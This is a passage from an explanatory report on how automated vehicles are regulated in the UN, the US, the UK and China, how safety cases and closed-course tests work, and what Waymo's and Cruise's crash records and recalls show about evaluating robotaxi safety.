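Even the definition of road users is unsettled. In May, an expert from Sentient Futures proposed including animals in the definition of other road users. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that the draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as that of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts wondered whether a wider definition would require cars to respond to insects. They postponed the decision. Test engineers face the same difficulty when choosing which animals to include on a course.

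Handing control back to a person also needs more work. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council proposed in September that the system check whether the person is physically able to operate the controls and has responded appropriately to the transition. The system would also have to keep control until the handover is complete, and stop safely if the person does not engage in time. These changes would address cases where a driver touches the wheel and glances at the road without understanding the situation.

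The forum plans to revise the rules over the next few years. Meanwhile, regulators and companies have been holding workshops since October on how to apply them. The non-binding guidance could receive final adoption in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026).

Regulation No. 185 will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months of the official notice, dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026). UN News had reported in June that the rules would enter into force in about a month, which was too early for this regulation. The global technical regulation has no equivalent date because each country decides whether and when to adopt it.

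### The United States and the Cybercab

American manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards. No federal authority approves a model before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test vehicles afterwards, demand information and seek a recall if a vehicle does not meet a standard or has a safety defect.

US federal vehicle safety standards cover equipment such as brakes, lights and seat belts, but none sets a general test of how well an automated driving system (ADS) drives. Federal law also requires the standards to be objective. The main brake standard for cars, for example, requires a stop within 70 m from 100 km/h and limits how hard the test driver may press the pedal. A track is well suited to checking this. The UN rules require an ADS to be "free from unreasonable risk" and leave the manufacturer to argue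 this in a safety case. Such a requirement would fit poorly into a US standard.

Tesla began commercial service in Austin, Texas, on 3 September 2026 with a small number of Cybercabs, which are designed to operate without a driver. The cars have no conventional steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, but Tesla told NHTSA that it had certified them as meeting all applicable standards. The agency opened an inquiry the same day.

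NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) opened an examination of how Tesla certified an estimated 1,000 vehicles. The agency will review the process and technical data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on a judgment that certain standards do not apply to the Cybercab. The manufacturer has to show, for instance, that the law allows it to leave out rear-view mirrors, even though they might seem pointless in a car without a driver.

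Opening the inquiry does not mean that NHTSA has found a violation. Certification covers the vehicle's equipment, so the outcome will not settle whether the Cybercab drives safely. Tesla could have applied every standard correctly and still have a controller that misjudges junctions, and a mistake in the paperwork would not show that the controller is dangerous.

The global technical regulation could fill part of this gap, but it does not automatically change American law. Under the 1998 agreement, a country that finds it cannot adopt a regulation must explain why to the forum in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Sidley's lawyers think the United States will almost certainly not copy the UN text into its own rules. NHTSA is instead updating its voluntary guidance, and safety cases are one of the proposed topics. NHTSA opened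 a year of public comment on 31 July 2026.

### California, the UK and China

American states can regulate who drives on their roads, and California requires separate permits to test with a safety driver, to test without one and to deploy vehicles to the public. A company that wants to charge passengers also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission. The first permit requires earlier tests in controlled conditions, so closed-course testing is a condition for starting on public roads. Evidence from those roads becomes more important at later stages.

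California can also suspend permits it has granted. In October 2023, the Department of Motor Vehicles suspended robotaxi company Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. The department judged the vehicles unsafe and accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information.

In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a national authorisation system. A vehicle must be able to drive itself "safely and legally" in the places and circumstances its authorisation covers. The government must write safety principles aimed at making authorised vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and at improving road safety overall. A named company is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and the Act makes it a crime to give false safety information or to withhold safety information in certain circumstances. The penalties give the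 company's managers a personal reason to make sure a safety case includes bad results.

The Act does not make passing any particular track test sufficient for authorisation. It leaves detailed requirements to regulations. In 2025 the government aimed to have these in place by the second half of 2027. For trials with a safety driver, the government's code of practice has long expected companies to test on closed roads or tracks first. As in California, those tests help determine whether a company is ready to begin trials on public roads.

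China combines a safety case with compulsory outside tests. It published its first mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721-2026, on 30 July 2026. The standard applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. Until then, the 2024 version remains a recommendation. Cheng (2026) reports in *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* that China has already given two Level 3 models conditional approval.

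Under China's new standard, assessors will audit the company's safety documents and review its ability to manage safety. A third party will then test the system in simulation, on a proving ground and on public roads, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*, a summary for European companies. The Chinese rules therefore give closed-course tests a larger formal role than the British Act does, but they still require evidence from real roads.

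The Chinese standard is also more detailed than the UN text, as China's representative indicated in January that it would be, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). For instance, if a Level 3 driver does not respond to a takeover request, the system must be able to change lanes and should try to stop at the roadside. It can stop in its lane if a severe failure makes reaching the roadside unsafe.

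A draft Chinese traffic law published in August would require a qualified institution to test whether an automated vehicle follows traffic rules before the manufacturer can get approval to produce it. Officials have also published draft test methods. The test would give assessors a clear result to compare between vehicles, but a vehicle could follow traffic rules and still drive unsafely.

Local rules in China govern trials and much of the early commercial service. Shanghai's rules, in force since 30 October 2026, require one remote safety officer per driverless vehicle unless the authorities allow each officer to supervise up to three. If a vehicle gets stuck, the company must get someone to it within 15 minutes. A safety case based on one officer per vehicle would need new evidence before the company moved to one officer for every three.

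### Writing the case after the decision

The most serious criticism of safety cases is that a company can decide to launch and then write the argument to justify that decision. It has spent years on the system and perhaps announced a launch date. Its engineers know which conclusion their managers want, and they choose most of the tests. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, has argued that people trying to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is, and that they should instead look for ways it could be dangerous.

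In September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Leaking fuel had probably reached a hot pipe. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, found that many of the people involved had treated it as paperwork, because they assumed from the start that an aircraft type that had flown for over 30 years was safe. More than 40% of the hazards it listed were still unresolved.

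A developer of automated vehicles with a genuine record of a few million clean supervised kilometres might still make the mistake of treating every remaining hazard as unlikely.

Supporters of safety cases reply that an independent assessor can challenge the argument. The UN rules, UL 4600 and the Chinese standard all provide for outside review. Review helps only if the assessor has the time and expertise to do it properly. Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ, the Nimrod project's independent adviser, had failed to read the reports properly before supporting their acceptance. An assessor who can choose new tests and see failed results is much harder to mislead than one who receives only a finished document.

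Authors can also write defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument, into the safety case. For the driverless taxis, they would record that all the test pedestrians were adults, what evidence could resolve this doubt and who is responsible for getting it. Readers can then see which doubts remain, which makes a known weakness harder to ignore. However, a team can still leave out the most awkward weakness, and it cannot list hazards it has not thought of.

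Monitoring after approval can catch some of the wrong assumptions in a safety case. Crashes are too rare to reveal most problems quickly, so companies also track events that tend to precede them. For example, a taxi company might assume that someone will step out in front of its cars once per 2,000 km, or ten times in 20,000 km. If its cars meet 20 such people in that distance, the assumption is almost certainly wrong, because 20 or more would occur by chance only about once in 290 tries if it were correct. At the pedestrian injury rate the safety case allows, the company would expect 0.004 injuries over the same distance, so it can detect the mistake much sooner by counting people who step out than by counting injuries.

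Finding measurements that reliably predict danger is harder. In October, the European Commission presented the UN group with research based on a large American study of human drivers. A randomly chosen crash scored as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time when judged by following distance, and about 83% of the time when judged by time to collision. A learned controller that doesn't detect a pedestrian may approach at a steady speed, and monitoring software that relies on the same detections won't record a near miss.

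In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, an international federation of motoring organisations, described the UN rules as a beginning and argued that operational experience would be the true test. The need for that experience is a good reason to require monitoring, but not to approve a system on a weak safety case, because passengers and pedestrians bear the risk while the evidence accumulates. A company can limit that risk by starting with a small fleet and stating in the safety case which results would make it stop.

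## What driving on public roads has shown

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver. Nobody sat in the driver's seat to prevent crashes, so this record avoids a weakness of supervised ones such as Avride's. Remote staff sometimes give the cars information, but their help is part of the normal service.

### Waymo's crash record

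Waymo compares its crashes with an estimate of how many average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected with human drivers | Reduction (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% (79% to 85%) |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% (77% to 85%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% (85% to 99%) |

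The counts follow from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but treat the human figures as exact.

Waymo's own safety researchers developed the method and published an earlier comparison in a peer-reviewed journal. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and 11 types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at junctions. The newer figures show the same pattern, with 15 injury crashes of this type where human drivers would have had 404. The reduction was much smaller for rear-end collisions, at 48%, perhaps because a car can do little about an inattentive driver behind it.

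### The human benchmark

The figure of 1,024 human injury crashes depends on several choices Waymo made. It leaves out motorways, where its cars have driven relatively little, and uses human crash and mileage data from the counties where it operates. It then gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Dense areas usually have more crashes per mile, so a fleet that works mainly in city centres would look worse than it is if compared with a county average.

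Waymo also corrects the human crash rate for unreported crashes. An estimate published by NHTSA suggests that police records miss about 32% of injury crashes, so Waymo divides the recorded human rate by 0.68. The correction comes from national data and may not suit every city, but even without it, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%, as the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 per million miles. Waymo does not make this correction for crashes involving serious injuries or airbag deployments.

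Minor crashes are harder to compare because robotaxi companies have had to report contacts that most drivers would ignore. In 41% of the reported collisions that Waymo analysed, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. Comparing injuries or airbag deployments avoids most of this problem.

Comparisons between robotaxis and human drivers also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. A collision between two human drivers is one crash but two crashed vehicles, and the human mileage includes both vehicles' miles. When a robotaxi hits another car, the company's total includes only the robotaxi's miles. In 2022, US police recorded 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. The second figure is the right comparison for a robotaxi fleet, and using the first would make the fleet look nearly twice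 as bad.

A robotaxi may also be empty when it crashes, which leaves fewer people to injure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared driverless crashes from all US operators with crashes involving human drivers. Among the more severe crashes, 28% of the driverless group injured someone, compared with 66% of the human group. When Jang counted only robotaxis with someone inside, the driverless share rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap.

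That result concerns injuries per crash, so it does not mean that Waymo's advantage per mile shrinks by 42%. Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, so empty cars cannot explain most of the difference.

The benchmark is still the average driver, so the comparison does not show whether Waymo meets the stricter standard of a competent and careful driver. Waymo has a model of an alert, sober driver for simulations, but it cannot calculate such a driver's crash rate because nobody records how many miles people drive while alert and sober.

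Waymo's cars are also newer than most. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re studied insurance claims over 25 million miles and found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent human-driven models. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the gap.

### An independent comparison

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by car insurers, made its own comparison in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The researchers read companies' descriptions of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors or company name. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the crashes.

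Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles, so Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The researchers had to use Waymo's own mileage figures, and their judgements about the crashes were subjective.

Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers in both comparisons, but the estimates of the human crash rate differ greatly. In San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo puts it at 6.71. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains only part of this gap. Much of the rest is probably due to location, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area and Waymo gave more weight to the streets where its cars drive. Waymo's reduction in San Francisco is 76% by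 the first benchmark and 90% by the second, so the size of the improvement is less certain than the narrow intervals suggest.

The findings on cyclists also disagree. Teoh and colleagues found three reportable crashes between driverless Waymo cars and cyclists, a rate 1.19 times that of human drivers. With so few crashes, the true ratio could be from 0.38 to 3.69. Waymo's larger dataset shows 9 injury crashes with cyclists, compared with an expected 65. Company reports may include minor contacts with cyclists that police records omit, but an outside analysis of the newer data would be useful.

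### What the mileage can settle

Waymo has enough miles to show that it causes fewer injuries than average human driving on these streets, but some results for single cities are much weaker. In three areas, Waymo reports no crashes with serious injuries, a reduction of 100%:

| Area | Driverless miles | Serious crashes expected with human drivers | Chance of having none at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
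| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 1 in 23,000 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 15% |

The Los Angeles result is strong evidence, but a fleet no safer than human drivers would have a reasonable chance of matching the Atlanta result.

It is not yet clear whether Waymo's fatal crash rate is lower than that of human drivers. Waymo groups deaths with serious injuries and says it has not driven far enough for a separate comparison to be statistically significant. Human drivers would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles, based on data collected by Teoh and colleagues. If all three of Waymo's serious crashes were fatal, the upper limit of the 95% interval would be 8.8 crashes, so its true rate could be as high as the human rate or higher. If none were fatal, the upper limit would be 3.7, which would suggest a lower rate. This comparison is rough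 because the human figures come from a slightly different set of cities and years.

A count of deaths also shows little about who caused them. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, so a death like this would count against Waymo in a city the comparison covers.

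The record supports a fairly precise claim about past road safety. On the surface streets of these five areas, Waymo had about 0.42 injury crashes per million kilometres, with an upper limit of 0.48. However, the figure combines many software versions, comes from areas that get very little snow, and excludes motorways, where Waymo's cars drove into construction zones before the 2026 recall. Waymo uses its internal tests and safety case, not this record, to decide whether a new version is safe enough to release.

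### Other operators

No other operator had published comparable data by July 2026. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies must report crashes but not mileage, and that only Waymo volunteers its driverless mileage. Zoox had 10 crashes in the study that a person would probably have reported to the police, but without its mileage, nobody outside the company can tell whether that is high or low for the distance driven.

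The same gap prevents a fair comparison with Tesla's driverless service. Any figures for Tesla cars with a supervising driver measure the driver and the software together. The Cybercab service is also very new. It launched in September with dozens of cars on Austin's streets, according to NOTUS's *Feds Open Probe Into Elon Musk's Autonomous Taxis* (2026).

Suppose Tesla ran 50 such cars for 100 miles a day each, or 1.8 million miles in a year. At the rates in Waymo's Austin benchmark, human drivers would have about six injury crashes over that distance, but only 0.3 serious ones. If the cars had no injury crashes that year, that would be good evidence that their injury rate was lower. But they would probably have no serious crashes even if they were no safer than human drivers.

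Jang compared the mix of crashes instead of their frequency, which avoided the need for mileage data. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes where one vehicle turned across another's path each made up a much smaller share of driverless crashes than of human drivers' crashes. This shows how the two groups' crashes differ, but a dangerous robotaxi fleet could have the same mix as a safe one.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

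In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo vehicle driving around a stopped school bus. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and children were getting off. Austin's school district documented 19 violations. In one, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Schools in Atlanta recorded six more violations.

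Waymo finished installing its software fix on 17 November, before it filed the formal recall on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus* (Wilson, 2026).

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles. It said most of the incidents it had identified happened after the software fix. It will examine whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that a query is not a finding that the fix failed. NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

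Without the total, nobody outside Waymo can tell how much the fix helped. The faulty software was on the road for at most 13 weeks before Waymo completed the update, and the period afterwards was much longer. If there were 20 incidents in those 13 weeks and 25 in the next 35 weeks of school, most would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen by more than half. But the cars would still be passing stopped buses, which the recall was meant to prevent.

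Waymo says it has improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a violation leads to a citation only if someone records and pursues it.

School buses are an ordinary hazard and easy to stage on a closed course. The recall described cars that slowed or stopped for a bus and then drove past it. A track test that ended when the car stopped would have counted as a success. To catch the failure, testers would have had to keep the bus there, perhaps with traffic building up behind the car, and see whether the car kept waiting.

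### Why the crash rate did not reveal the fault

Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, so the incidents did not add to the crash rate. A car can pass many stopped buses without hitting anyone, because usually no child is in its path.

Even an occasional collision with a child would barely change the overall injury-crash rate. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year, roughly Waymo's recent pace, and illegally passes one school bus a week. If one pass in 500 hits a child, the fleet will hit a child about once every ten years. That would add about 0.0005 injury crashes per million miles to Waymo's rate of 0.67, an increase of less than 0.1%.

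The fault affects one small term in the sum R = Σ f(s) × h(s), while safer driving at junctions reduces several large ones. Waymo's cars can therefore be much safer overall than average human drivers, yet less safe near a school bus than a careful driver. The low total is a good reason to keep the fleet on the road despite the fault, but it doesn't justify tolerating the fault, since the people at risk are children and the company knows what its cars are doing wrong.

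### The Cruise crash

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the car then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 m. Teoh and colleagues say the dragging probably injured her further. They name this crash and the Tempe crash as two that were enough to shut down driverless programmes.

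Pulling over is often the right way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here it was very dangerous because the car had hit a person who was still underneath it. The system needed to detect both the collision with a person and her position, but its sensors had a poor view under the car.

Ordinary pedestrian tests do not cover this sequence. A dummy crosses the track, and the testers usually end the run once the car has either stopped in time or hit it. Simulations often end at the first collision too. A developer could therefore run thousands of pedestrian tests without learning what its car does in the ten seconds after an impact.

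After the crash, it was obvious which test had been missing. Engineers can place a dummy under a stationary car on a closed course and check that the car does not move. They might also have found the problem before the crash by asking what the car would do after each test that ended in a collision. But a person can end up under a car in many ways besides being thrown into its path by another vehicle, and testers cannot stage them all.

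### What crash reports leave out

Investigators and researchers rely heavily on the crash reports that US companies have had to file since 2021 under NHTSA's Standing General Order. A company must report a crash if automation was engaged within the 30 seconds before it and the crash meets certain thresholds. In June 2025, NHTSA raised the property damage threshold to bring it closer to the one for human drivers.

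The reports take a lot of work to use. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 records, which described only 977 incidents because companies had filed updates and duplicates. Companies also fill in the forms differently. For driverless trips, Waymo enters "none" as the operator type, while Cruise entered a remote operator. Jang found that a search for "none" from 2021 to 2024 returned 455 Waymo crashes and only one from another company.

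Companies write the crash descriptions themselves and can redact parts of them. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a report from June 2026 in which a speeding SUV hit a Waymo stopped at a red light. The SUV's driver went to hospital with serious injuries. The report omits the day and the street, and wrongly lists Scottsdale, Arizona, as being in California.

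The wording can also mislead people who analyse the reports. Jang used a language model to classify crashes from their descriptions. In 26 crashes, the recorded points of contact showed that the automated vehicle had hit the other vehicle, but the model classified only 7 of them that way. Jang attributes the mismatch to the operators' framing. In another 237 crashes, the form named a police agency, but the description did not mention the police and made the crash sound too minor to report.

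A larger omission is that crash reports don't cover a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone. The evidence of that fault came from videos and school districts. If reporting rules also covered serious traffic violations and near misses, regulators could learn of a problem before it caused a collision. Requiring mileage figures would let them see whether such events were becoming more common.

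### Who bears the risk

If only road driving can establish a crash rate, passengers, pedestrians and other drivers bear the risk while a company measures it. Waymo responds by citing a RAND study that compared deploying systems slightly safer than human drivers with waiting years for much better ones. In the study's model, earlier deployment prevented more harm. Jonathan Adkins, head of the Governors Highway Safety Association, makes a related complaint in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human drivers*, that people expect automated vehicles to be "flawless" while accepting human drivers' record.

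These are good arguments for letting Waymo continue. By Waymo's own benchmark, human drivers would have had 841 more injury crashes over the same distance. The arguments are much weaker for a new system, because the RAND argument depends on the system already being safer than human drivers, and nobody can be sure of that before deployment. One company's record also does not show that another company's controller is safe.

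An overall benefit also does not make the risk fair to people who never agreed to it, such as the pedestrian in San Francisco. A company should at least keep that risk small until it has better evidence.

### Staged deployment

Waymo expanded its driverless service in stages. It drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. In San Francisco, it went from 70,000 miles in 2022 to 13.5 million in 2024. A small first stage limits the harm a bad system can do, but it provides little evidence about crashes. Human drivers would have had only about 0.14 injury crashes over Waymo's first 74,000 miles, so a record with no injury crashes was likely whether or not the system was safer than they are. At that stage, hard braking, traffic violations and errors in the car's predictions are more informative.

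As mileage grows, a company can set stopping rules based on injuries. Suppose human drivers have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, and a new system is secretly twice as dangerous:

| Rule | Chance of stopping a system as safe as human drivers | Chance of stopping one twice as dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Stop at 8 injury crashes in the first 1 million miles | 4% | 48% |
| Stop at 18 injury crashes in the first 3 million miles | 4% | 86% |

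The longer test is better at catching the dangerous system but exposes the public to more of its crashes. The company should set the rule before testing starts, because managers who have seen the results can usually find a reason to treat the latest crash as an exception.

The larger the fleet, the more injury crashes result from a delay in stopping the dangerous system. If each car drives 100 miles a day, a month's delay causes about one extra injury crash with 100 cars and about 226 with 20,000. Waymo reportedly plans to expand to 20,000 cars, five times its current fleet. IIHS president David Harkey says the present data system "isn't good enough" for continuously monitoring a large-scale expansion.

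Counting injuries would not have stopped the school-bus violations or prevented the Cruise crash. A company therefore also needs rules triggered by single events. For example, if a car moves with a person underneath it, the company should suspend driverless service until it understands why. For the school-bus violations, a narrower response could be enough, such as keeping cars away from bus routes at pick-up and drop-off times until the fix has worked on the track and in supervised driving.

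Each new city, type of road or major software change should start with its own smaller deployment. For example, testing a few cars with safety drivers on motorways with roadworks might have revealed Waymo's construction-zone fault before thousands of cars had the same software.
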